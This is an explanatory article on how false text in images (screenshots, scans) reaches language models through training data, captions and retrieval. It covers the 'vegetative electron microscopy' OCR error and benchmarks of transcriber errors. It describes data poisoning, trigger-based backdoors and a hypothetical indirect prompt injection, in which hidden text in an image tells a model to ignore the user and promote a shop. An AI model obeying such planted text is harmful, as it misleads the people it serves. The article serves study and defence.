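# Data poisoning through text in images: how false content reaches AI models and whether it lasts

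## How text in an image can reach an AI model

Data poisoning means placing content in an AI model's training data, or in a store of documents that the model consults, so that the model's later output changes. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the first case in deep neural networks to stickers digitally added to stop signs in training photographs. Later work turned to ordinary digital text. Scanned pages, screenshots, memes and photographed signs combine image and text, because they contain words stored only as pixels. Programs can search and copy the word "tea" in a text file, where it is stored as three character codes, but a search won't find it in a screenshot until software has recognized the letters.

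Some of this text is false, either deliberately or by accident. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use "attack" only for intentional acts but allow that people may also trigger a weakness by accident. "Poisoning" normally implies intent too, but a scanning error that ends up in training data does similar damage without an attacker, so "accidental poisoning" is a fair name for it.

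In a hypothetical example, someone posts a screenshot made to look like a clinic notice: "Celery-seed tea replaces blood-pressure tablets after ten days." The claim is false, and a patient who believed it could come to harm. What would have to happen for an AI model to repeat the claim?

### Training, stored knowledge and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, sets most of them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes pretraining as the stage where a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. For text, the training software feeds in a passage, the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts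 the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. It repeats this across the training corpus, the collection of text on which the model trains. NIST cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for one very large model. Nobody reads a corpus of that size, and the procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so the model is trained to predict the text of the clinic notice in the same way as the text of a pharmacology textbook.

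Later training stages use less data. In continued pretraining, a developer gives a finished model more of the same kind of training on new documents, such as a hospital's archive. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of data to adapt the model to a task. One common kind uses example requests and replies to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often get these examples from crowdworkers or open-source communities and have trouble vetting them.

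A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a document or picture in its input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe pretraining as compressing corpora into parameters, which keeps some of the content of the original pages but not the pages themselves. The usual test is to ask a question such as "Can celery-seed tea replace blood-pressure tablets?" with no image attached and no search tool switched on.

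In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents or images when a user asks a question, then gives the best matches to the model along with the question. NIST points out that this lets people change what a system draws on without retraining the model.

Two kinds of software can extract words from an image. Classical optical character recognition (OCR) matches shapes to letters. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, so it can transcribe a page, describe it or answer questions about it. *LightOnOCR* (2026) presents a small vision-language model built for transcription, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A projector merges neighbouring patches and converts the result into the form in which a language model receives words. That language model, called the decoder,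 then writes out text token by token.

### Four routes for one screenshot

**Transcription into a text corpus.** Suppose the screenshot also appears in a PDF leaflet. Developers want the text in PDFs because there is so much of it. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for extracting it, in which a vision-language model reads each page and writes plain text that others can use to train language models. If the toolkit transcribes the notice, the false sentence becomes ordinary text, and even a model that takes only text can learn it. Unless the developer records where the text came from, nothing will show that it came from an image. People also turn images into text by hand when they retype a screenshot into a comment.

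**Captions.** Developers train many vision-language models on images paired with short texts, often the descriptions that web authors write for blind readers. The caption's wording affects how much of a false claim reaches the model as text. For an image of a fake clinic notice, the caption "Clinic: celery-seed tea replaces blood-pressure tablets" contains the whole claim. "Clinic notice about herbal tea" gives only the topic, so the model would have to get the claim from the image itself. "Fake clinic notice, do not share" would work against the claim.

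**Direct use as a training image.** The developer gives the model the image itself and trains it to produce an output, such as a transcription or the answer to a question. The toolkit from Poznanski and colleagues also depends on this, since its vision-language model was trained on 260,000 sampled pages. This training is meant to teach reading, but the same weights hold both reading skill and stored knowledge. A developer therefore cannot assume that the model learns nothing from the content of the pages, or that anything it does learn would show up in its answers to text-only questions.

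**Reading at answer time.** A model can read text in an image while answering a question, even if its training ended months before. For example, a worried patient might upload the screenshot to a chatbot and ask whether it is right. Or a clinic's help system might hold the leaflet among its documents, and the retrieval software might fetch it when somebody asks about blood pressure. In either case, the model reads the notice and may rely on it in its answer.

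### The chain behind a lasting effect

Six things must happen for the false claim to become part of a model's lasting knowledge. Someone must place the image where a data collector will find it, the collector must take it, something must turn the pixels into words, the filters must keep it, the model must learn the claim, and what the model learned must survive later training. The routes meet these conditions in different ways.

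| Condition | Transcription | Captions | Training image | Reading at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed | On a web page or in a document | On a web page, with a caption | In a document or image collection | In a chat or a document store |
| Collected | Developer saves the file | Developer saves picture and caption | Developer saves the picture | User uploads it, or retrieval fetches it |
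| Turned into words | OCR, a vision-language model or a person | The caption writer, in part or whole | The model, during training | The model, or OCR just before it |
| Kept by filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the system screens its inputs |
| Learned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Retained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed |

Collecting images from the web takes an extra step. The best-known public source of web data is Common Crawl, a foundation that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes its output as an open archive of page text and metadata. A page in such an archive generally contains a screenshot's address, not the screenshot itself, so someone has to download the image separately. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that capture by Common Crawl does not by itself put a document into a pretraining corpus.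 Developers select from the archive and discard much of it.

Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the pixels in an image to text, can fail in two ways. It may garble the notice so badly that no claim is left, or it may misread an accurate page and introduce a falsehood that no one wrote.

The text must then pass the filters used to clean web data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set, which includes removal of duplicates, simple rules about length and repetition, a language check and an automatic quality score. The paper estimates a planted text's chance of inclusion by multiplying the probabilities of the successive stages. It studies typed comments, whereas text in an image must also be transcribed. If each of the first four conditions held half the time, independently of the others,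 one copy in sixteen would get into the corpus. A single screenshot would probably be left out, but a campaign that posted ten thousand would probably get some in. Checks on length, language and repetition don't test whether a text is true, so a short, grammatical, false sentence about tea can pass them.

Even if the notice enters the corpus, the model may not learn its claim. The notice is one sentence among trillions of tokens, and many other sentences contain advice that patients should keep taking their tablets. What the model later produces may depend on how often the claim appears, in how many wordings, and how much text contradicts it. Researchers therefore report a poison rate, the share of training tokens or examples that is poisoned. The same number of copies makes up a far larger share of a small fine-tuning set than of a pretraining corpus, so a poison rate is hard to interpret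 without knowing which training stage it refers to.

Retention is a separate condition because developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that developers usually fine-tune the model on example replies and then train it on human preferences, using different data at each stage. Either stage may weaken the false claim, leave it intact or only stop the model from stating it. For this reason, Fendley and colleagues treat persistence as a separate measure of whether an effect outlasts further training on clean data, deliberate defences or a change of task. If a developer trains a replacement model from scratch, the new model doesn't use the old weights, so the claim has to pass through the chain again.

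Reading at answer time skips nearly all of this, because the image only has to reach the model in legible form. The model's weights don't change, so nothing remains in the model after the conversation ends or the administrator deletes the leaflet. But the leaflet can mislead patients for as long as it stays in the clinic's document store, even if that is three years. One route can also lead to another. If a patient posts the chatbot's wrong answer online, the false content from the image becomes typed text that a crawler can collect.

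Specialists disagree on whether supplying false documents to a model when it answers a question counts as poisoning. Fendley and colleagues count only attacks on training and fine-tuning. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) puts tampered retrieval documents under the same heading as tampered training data. NIST's glossary ties poisoning to the training stage, but its text also includes the phrase "knowledge base poisoning" for retrieval systems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the word "poisoning" is not enough without saying what was poisoned. They are right, if only because the repairs differ so much. An administrator can delete a bad file in a minute, while a developer who finds a false claim in a model's weights may have to retrain the model.

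### Repeating a claim, storing it and acting on it

Reports of "poisoned" AI often run together three outcomes that call for different evidence.

In the weakest case, a model repeats the claim while the image is in view. If a patient uploads the notice and the chatbot replies that celery-seed tea can replace the tablets, the chatbot has given dangerous advice, but we can't tell anything from the exchange about its training data. A study will also overstate the problem if it counts "The notice claims that the tea replaces tablets" as a failure, because that reply accurately transcribes the notice, whereas "You can stop your tablets" adopts the claim.

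A stronger finding is that the model repeats the claim from stored knowledge. To show this, a tester opens a new conversation without the image, turns off search and any memory of earlier chats, and asks the question in text alone. Even then, a wrong answer does not quite prove that the screenshot caused it, because models make mistakes on their own and the same claim may have reached the training corpus as typed text from somewhere else. The cleanest test compares two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training included the image. Almost nobody outside a laboratory can run that comparison, so evidence from commercial chatbots tends to rest on how unusual the claim is, since a stranger phrase could have come from fewer places.

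Acting on a false claim is different from stating it. NIST describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, uses its output to do things such as calling a program, and feeds the results back in. An agent with access to a pharmacy account might cancel the patient's repeat order after reading the leaflet. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that access to tools turns errors in text into effects in the outside world. An agent could cancel the order without ever stating that the tea works, or it could repeat the claim in conversation while a rule in the software blocks any change to a prescription. An action also doesn't show where the falsehood came from, since an agent can act on stored knowledge as well as on a document it is reading.

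### False claims and hidden instructions

Harmful text in a picture can instead be a command to the model. Suppose the screenshot also contained faint text telling the model to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain shop. This is indirect prompt injection, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define as malicious instructions placed in outside content that later enters the prompt. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. The model may therefore obey text that the chatbot's operator meant it only to read.

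The clinic notice makes a statement about tea rather than giving an instruction, and it causes harm if the model treats that statement as true. A filter that removes commands from uploaded images would therefore miss it, and training a model to disregard instructions from third parties would not help either. Fact-checking might catch the statement, but it would miss an instruction such as "recommend this shop", which is neither true nor false.

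Planted facts also differ from backdoors, in which poisoned training data makes a model misbehave only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the prompt. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists triggers that range from single words and writing styles to visual patterns too faint for people to notice. A false fact doesn't need a trigger. If the celery-seed claim is stored in the model's weights, an ordinary question from a patient who has never seen the screenshot is enough to make the model repeat it.

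## A scanning error that language models learned: "vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Scanning electron microscopy (SEM) is a real technique that sweeps a beam of electrons across a specimen to build up a picture of its surface, and "vegetative" is a bacteriology term for a cell that is growing, as opposed to a dormant spore. The combined phrase nevertheless appears in about two dozen scientific papers, and several language models have produced it. If the usual account is right, software produced the false term while digitising an old page and models later learned it, which makes this a case of accidental poisoning by the transcription route.

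### From a two-column page to 22 papers

Retraction Watch (2025) reported the scanning theory in February 2025, crediting it to Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers. He pointed to a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. The words belong to separate sentences, but software that reads straight across the page joins them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) later named two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* as the source.

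The software recognized the letters correctly but read across columns, joining words that didn't belong together. This kind of mistake is hard to catch afterwards because a spellchecker accepts every word and the joined phrase is grammatical. Newer transcription tools also have to read columns in the right order.

Decades later the phrase appeared in papers from Iran. Snoswell and colleagues found it in the English captions and abstracts of two papers, from 2017 and 2019, and attributed it to a separate accident. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot. Readers commenting on the Retraction Watch story transliterated them as *robeshi* and *royashi*. An author who mistyped the dot, or a translation program that misread it, would turn "scanning electron microscopy" into "vegetative electron microscopy". In a follow-up, Retraction Watch reported that the phrase might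 have come from such a typo rather than from questionable use of AI.

The evidence for a translation error is fairly good, at least for the papers. Most of them have authors from Iran. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, noticed that many of the papers print the abbreviation SEM right after the phrase, in one case along with the model number of a Philips microscope. Someone who had copied a garbled line about bacteria would have no reason to add the abbreviation for *scanning* electron microscopy. These are reader comments, but anyone can check them on Google Scholar. According to Retraction Watch, the Swiss-based publisher MDPI corrected the phrase in one article to "scanning electron microscopy", which also fits a translation error.

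The two accidents may also have reinforced each other. A commenter at Language Hat imagined a tired translator who doubts the phrase, searches for it, finds it in the digitised 1950s text and concludes that it is a real term. This could have happened, but nobody has identified a translator who did it.

The phrase attracted attention in November 2022, when a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym posted about it on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published papers. He had found it in a 2022 article in a Springer Nature journal. He told Magazinov, who searched Google Scholar and found more examples. Retraction Watch counted "nearly two dozen" articles in February 2025, and Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 that April. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* puts the number at "dozens", which is too many.

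Springer Nature retracted the 2022 article in 2024, citing a compromised review process, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". A fraud investigator had already matched the paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale. Such advertisements are a common sign of a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for paying authors. Elsevier at first defended the wording in a 2024 paper it had published. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The specimen in that paper was cellulose made by bacteria. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier later issued a correction.

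### How the Queensland team tested models

Magazinov suspected that an AI model had picked up the phrase from the 1959 article and passed it on to people using the model to write papers. Snoswell and colleagues tested the first part of this idea by prompting models with snippets of the original papers and checking whether they continued with the nonsense term or a sensible one. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, which draws on an interview with Witzenberger, specifies that the snippets came from the two 1950s papers. The models received no image, so if they produced the nonsense term, it had to come from stored knowledge or from the snippet's wording.

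| Model | Developer and release | Completed the snippets with the phrase? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google, 2018 | No |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | No |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-3.5 (instruct version) | OpenAI, 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 | Anthropic, 2024 | Yes |

The team published a screenshot of GPT-3.5's ranked predictions for one snippet. The 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase, and the team describes them as 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction. The article doesn't give the number of snippets tested or a success rate for each model, so the result for GPT-3 is no more precise than "consistently".

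The team then compared what developers had disclosed about their training data. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists Common Crawl, the public web archive, among its sources. GPT-2 had learned from web pages that Reddit users linked to, and BERT from books and Wikipedia. Since the phrase appeared with GPT-3, the team named Common Crawl as the "most likely vector". Freethink notes that the team could make this connection only because OpenAI had disclosed its use of the archive.

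A model that continues a 1950s passage with a scrambled line may only be reproducing text it has memorised. It might still answer correctly if asked whether vegetative electron microscopy is a real technique, but the team doesn't report asking that. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the claim in Freethink's headline that AI "thinks" the phrase is real.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still complete the snippets this way. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1044*, lists only the original article by Snoswell and colleagues and the first Retraction Watch story.

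### Did the models learn it from the scan?

It is reasonable to infer that GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl, but the fact that GPT-3 produces it does not prove this, because GPT-3 and GPT-2 differ in other ways too. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters, and larger models are better at memorising rare text, so the phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorising it. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections of books whose contents it never described. BERT is a poor comparison for a different reason, because it was trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a passage.

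Even if GPT-3 learned the phrase from Common Crawl, the page it came from is still unknown. The Common Crawl data used to train GPT-3 covered 2016 to 2019. By then, the digitised 1950s text and the abstract of the 2017 Iranian paper could both have been online, and perhaps the 2019 one too. The model might have learned the phrase from any of these. The phrase may therefore have first appeared in the scan even if the model learned it from a later paper. If the Farsi typo arose independently, the scan might not have contributed at all.

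It is also unclear how text from the scan would have entered Common Crawl, which mostly supplies the text of web pages. Old journal articles are usually online as PDFs or page images. For the scan to be the direct source, someone must also have put the joined-up words online as web text, and Snoswell and colleagues don't name a page where this happened. Abstracts could enter much more easily because journals often put them on web pages. A commenter at Retraction Watch found a 2020 paper with the phrase in its abstract on the journal's website but not in the PDF.

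The best evidence that models learned the phrase from the scan is that they produce it when prompted with 1950s passages about bacteria. A model that had seen the phrase only in recent Iranian abstracts would be less likely to produce it there. But these passages discuss vegetative cells and electron microscopy, and those words alone might cue a phrase the model had learned elsewhere.

The origin is even harder to establish for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Their training data could have included the PubPeer comments from 2022, a 2023 story in the Spanish newspaper *El País* that mentioned the phrase, and many of the later papers. Their completions show that the phrase was probably still in circulation when the developers collected their data, but give very little evidence about whether the models learned it from a scan.

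Two tests could help show whether a model learned the phrase from the scrambled scan or from the later papers. Software that ignores a column boundary joins many lines across it, so the same scan should contain other nonsense phrases that no Iranian author ever repeated. If a model also completes those, it must have seen the scrambled text. If it completes only "vegetative electron microscopy", the later papers are the more likely source, although a model can also forget lines that it saw only once. In the second test, a tester could give the model the methods section of a modern materials paper, stop just before the name of the microscope, and compare the results with those from the 1950s snippets. A model that had learned the phrase from the later papers should produce it more readily in the modern setting.

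Searching the training corpus would be better than either. Software can already search open corpora of more than a trillion tokens for an exact phrase, and the dates and addresses of the matches would show which versions a model could have read. A developer could also train two small models, one with the scanned text and one without. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the corpora behind the models in question, so outsiders can do neither for them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that restricted information about how developers build and deploy models threatens the conclusions researchers draw from them, and that closed models are, with some exceptions, ill-suited to science. In this case, tests can show what a closed model outputs, but researchers have to guess the cause from a list of dataset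 names.

There is even less evidence for the second half of Magazinov's theory, that models then spread the phrase into new papers. Nobody has shown that a model wrote the phrase into any particular one of the 22 papers. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it can't have written the papers from 2017 and 2019. Snoswell and colleagues observe that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were using models that produced it. But authors copying from earlier papers, or more translations with the same one-dot error, would also produce that rise.

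Published descriptions of the case vary in confidence. Freethink wrote that the team had "seemingly proven" Magazinov right. The AI Incident Database describes the case as "possibly due to" contamination from Common Crawl, a wording closer to what the evidence supports.

### Why the phrase is hard to remove

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", by which they mean an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. They suggest that it may now be permanently embedded in AI knowledge bases. The metaphor is good for the web, where old copies lie about for decades, but misleading for models, because a new one trained from scratch on clean data would be free of the phrase. (Whether a falsehood survives further training of the *same* model is a different matter.)

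The phrase is difficult to clean from training data. A keyword filter could drop every page that contains it, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, this would also drop legitimate mentions, including their own article. The filter would also remove Retraction Watch's reports, any correction notice that quotes the old wording, and any digitised article that contains the scanning error, along with that article's sound bacteriology. This loss might be acceptable for a meaningless phrase, because a model never trained on the phrase has no error to unlearn. But that model would also lack the information it needs to warn a user who uploads one of the 22 papers.

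A filter can also miss text it should catch. A caption in the team's article gives the joined text as "vegetative electron micro…". If the word breaks off there at the end of a line, a search for the complete phrase would miss the original source of the error. Even so, this error is easy to search for, because the three words almost never occur together. The false claim in the hypothetical clinic notice about celery-seed tea would be harder to find, because it can be worded in many ways and accurate pages also mention celery, tea and blood pressure.

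Few researchers outside large technology companies have the computers to clean Common Crawl, which runs to millions of gigabytes. Snoswell and colleagues add that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct commercial training sets. Models may also be adding new copies of the error. François Chollet, an AI researcher who took no part in the study, told Freethink that he expects more such problems as future datasets include more machine-written text.

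All these remedies depend on someone knowing about the error. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches 130 million articles every week for suspicious wording. Its list now includes "vegetative electron microscopy," which could be added only after a chemist noticed the odd phrase in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater.

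## Turning page images into training text

Outsiders can only guess how "vegetative electron microscopy" entered the training data of closed models, but some developers publish how they turn documents into training text. Their descriptions show where a false sentence would pass through, and where software might produce one that nobody wrote.

### From a PDF to a corpus

Developers turned to PDFs when they began to run out of web pages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, reports in *FinePDFs* (2025) that it had effectively used up the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl and then found a large supply of PDFs in the same archive.

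A PDF made with a word processor usually stores its characters and their positions on the page, and a program called a parser can copy them. But Poznanski and colleagues point out that the format doesn't reliably record their reading order. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of pages. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) notes that any corpus built by copying embedded text therefore leaves out most scanned pages.

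Some text embedded in PDFs is also useless. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small Tamil language model built partly from books. The team wrote a script to sort PDFs by what it could extract. In one batch from a digital library, 5,006 of 8,053 files had only page images or an empty text layer. A 225-page book for teaching spoken Tamil yielded 320,902 characters, none of them Tamil, because the file stored its Tamil in Latin letters or an obsolete encoding.

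The choice between copying and transcribing can determine whether text in an image reaches the corpus. Suppose the fake clinic notice about celery-seed tea is a picture in a leaflet whose other paragraphs are ordinary digital text. A parser that copies only embedded characters will skip the notice, but a transcriber that works from an image of the whole page will include it with the rest of the text.

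Hugging Face used both methods. According to joshuaberkowitz.us, Docling copied embedded text, while the vision-language model RolmOCR transcribed PDFs made of images. The pipeline then removed duplicates, identified languages and anonymised personal information. The Allen Institute for AI took a simpler approach for its open model Olmo 3, converting its whole collection of academic PDFs with olmOCR, the toolkit from Poznanski and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

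Sometimes a library transcribed the pages years before they became training text. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled a training corpus from openly licensed and out-of-copyright material, including digitised books and periodicals from libraries and about two million books from the Internet Archive. They developed tools to correct poor OCR, but report that some of the originals had deteriorated beyond recovery. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918 almost entirely from the Internet Archive's existing OCR.

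After filtering, developers decide how much of each source to put in the final training mix. The amount of transcribed text varies widely:

| Corpus | Total tokens | Tokens from transcribed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining mix | About 6 trillion | 805 billion (13.6%) |
| FinePDFs | About 3 trillion | Part of the total, which also includes embedded text |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion | Part of the total, including old books and periodicals |
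| Agaram 2.5B training run | 50 billion | About 0.9 billion (2%) |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 6.75 billion | 6.70 billion (99%) |

The figure for Olmo 3 counts everything that went through olmOCR, whether or not it came from a scan. Many of those 83.8 million academic documents probably had good embedded text, but a vision-language model rewrote all of them as plain text, so its mistakes could affect any of them. An error in one token per thousand would put about 800 million wrong tokens into the mix.

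### Transcribers that correct spelling

A vision-language model writes its transcription with a language model, so it may replace an unlikely word on the page with a likely one. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called FaithC4 to measure how often this happens.

Researchers took 1,455 single-page documents from a collection of web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters in each document and rendered it as a clean, legible page. Because they had made the alterations, they knew exactly what a faithful transcription should contain.

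The team altered the text in three ways. Scrambling shuffled the inner letters of a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". Visual substitution swapped some letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and random substitution replaced every letter ("xkpmewqi"). The team didn't use scrambling on Chinese text because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Each document also had an unaltered version for comparison.

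The researchers ran 15 systems on these pages. Two were traditional OCR programs (Tesseract and docTR), five were vision-language models specialised in transcription, and eight were general-purpose vision-language models. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text on the page and didn't mention misspellings. The main measure was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words on the page.

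On unaltered English pages, error rates ranged from 0.14% to 3.04%. Altering the pages raised the rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for traditional OCR, by 0.10 to 3.42 points for the specialised models, and by up to 6.90 points for the general-purpose models. Gemini-3-Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points.

A higher error rate could simply mean that strange words are harder to read, so the researchers counted how often a system that misread a scrambled English word had written the original spelling instead. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

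| System | Type | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General-purpose | 3.00% | 27.35% | About 0.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised | 1.96% | 53.69% | About 1.1% |
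| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.81% | 58.63% | About 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose | 10.40% | 46.37% | About 4.8% |

The 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B is a share of its errors, because the table leaves out words that the system copied correctly. The paper's prose wrongly describes such figures as shares of all the scrambled words. olmOCR-2-7B copied more than 95% of those words unchanged and restored about one in 35, roughly a twentieth of the rate that 58.63% suggests. The tendency is still real, and it appears in the same family of tools that transcribed Olmo 3's PDFs.

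Scrambling some words on a page also caused mistakes in the unaltered words. olmOCR-2-7B's error rate on those words rose from 0.42% to 3.76%, and the rate for Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, rose from 0.40% to 2.93%.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues highlighted a single word on each English page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with visual substitutions, but none of the words with random letters. It restored 10% of six-letter scrambled words and none with eight or more letters. Restorations happened almost entirely where the model's internal activations for the altered word were most similar to those for the original. The model's attention to the highlighted word was slightly lower in those cases, but the researchers attribute the restorations to the similarity, not to attention. Some of the model's other errors came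 from elsewhere on the page. For example, it read "health" as "keto" on a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet.

Telling the models to copy every error exactly cut the extra mistakes by roughly 30 to 50% in the two models tested. It also made them slightly less accurate on clean pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Going back to traditional OCR can also introduce errors, since Tesseract got about 40% of words wrong on unaltered Korean pages.

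FaithC4 gives no direct evidence about false claims, because it tested altered letters rather than altered meanings. "Celery-seed tea replaces blood-pressure tablets after ten days" has no spelling mistakes, so a spelling corrector would leave it alone and a faithful transcriber would correctly copy it word for word. We can't tell from the results whether a model would change "replaces" to a more medically sensible word. If the notice were full of typing errors, a transcriber that fixed some of them might even help the hoaxer by raising the text's score on a filter that measures fluency.

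### Invented text on damaged pages

The pages in FaithC4 were sharp and evenly printed. Real archives contain stains, faded type and bad scans, which leave more room for guesswork. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) tested 17 systems on 175 microfilm images from an archive dating mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the archive is typewritten reports by government agencies. Historians and human-rights investigators use it to identify victims, so a wrong name can do serious harm.

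By the usual measures, vision-language models did better than traditional OCR. The best, Qwen 3.6, got a median of 1.72% of characters wrong per page, compared with 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract. But its mean error rate was 11.17%, which indicates that it did very well on most pages and failed badly on a few.

The researchers then read the transcriptions and classed an error as a hallucination if the text was plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the image. By this definition, mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a smudged page would be an ordinary reading error, while adding a plausible word that isn't on the page would be a hallucination.

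Most of the vision-language models compared on one unreadable patch of film produced plausible Spanish or English words for it. The models that accept prompts had been instructed not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' training and not from faint traces on the film.

Bad film doesn't explain all the errors. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page, even where the list was clear. Elsewhere they replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the original was legible. A swapped name barely affects the character error rate, because a page has thousands of characters and the name has perhaps ten. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't report how often each occurs, so their study can't be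 used to estimate how many invented names a large corpus contains.

Benchmarks can miss hallucination. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bug during the development of olmOCR 2 left blank pages out of the training data, and the resulting model produced text when given a blank page. The developers fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark scores stayed the same.

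If invented text enters a corpus, it is accidental poisoning that is particularly hard to trace. Someone who doubts the clinic notice can look for whoever posted it, but a name that a transcriber added to a list has no author. Only someone who checks the original image can discover that the name was never there.

### What the filters measure

After transcription, software discards text that looks unsuitable for training. Kocur used four tests on the Polish scans. At least 60% of a document's characters had to be letters, which removed tables and failed scans. Common function words had to make up at least 3% of the words, and letters with Polish accents had to be frequent enough to rule out other languages. The fourth test rejected documents with more than a trace of Cyrillic. A Polish leaflet containing the clinic notice would probably pass all four.

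Other filters estimate quality. Hugging Face publishes one classifier that scores OCR quality in English and others that score educational value in many languages. Filtering by educational value might favour textbooks over hoaxes and so indirectly reduce the number of false claims. But these classifiers assess how a text is written, so a false but confident notice about medicine could still score well.

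A filter that checks whether one text agrees with another can also miss OCR errors. While preparing fine-tuning data for an earlier model, Kumaresan and colleagues used a language model to score question-and-answer pairs based on book passages. It gave 0.97 to an answer drawn from a passage in which OCR had turned nearly every consonant into the same letter. The answer matched its source because it copied the only readable string in the passage.

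Detectors built for OCR errors usually look for damaged words. Kocur's detectors looked for stray symbols inside words, digits attached to letters, capitals in the middle of words, and words of four or more letters without a vowel. They flagged 1.83% of words in the scanned documents and 0.26% of words in texts that people had transcribed. Kocur treated the second figure as the false-alarm rate, subtracted it from the first, and estimated that 1.57% of the words in the scanned documents were corrupted.

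The detector found under 2% of words suspicious, but nearly half of the passages that Kocur tried to correct by hand were unusable. Kocur drew twenty short passages from the scanned documents. Eleven were in good condition, with 0.68% of characters wrong. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved two columns line by line, carried in a fragment from a neighbouring article, or broken off a clause in the middle of a word. The sample was small, with twenty passages from twelve documents, so the true share of unusable passages could plausibly be a quarter or two thirds. Kocur also worked alone and without the page images.

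The Tamil team had a similar experience with a "garble score" that compared a document's words with a vocabulary taken from modern web text. They read 20 documents that the score had flagged and 20 that it had passed. Only 12 of the flagged documents were garbled. Ten of the passed documents came from OCR, and three of those had interleaved columns. A score based on single words can't detect interleaved columns, just as a spellchecker couldn't detect the column error behind "vegetative electron microscopy". The score also flagged 29% of a clean collection of classical Tamil texts, because the old words weren't in its vocabulary. The team eventually applied the score only to books and OCR output, and didn't use it on the classical texts.

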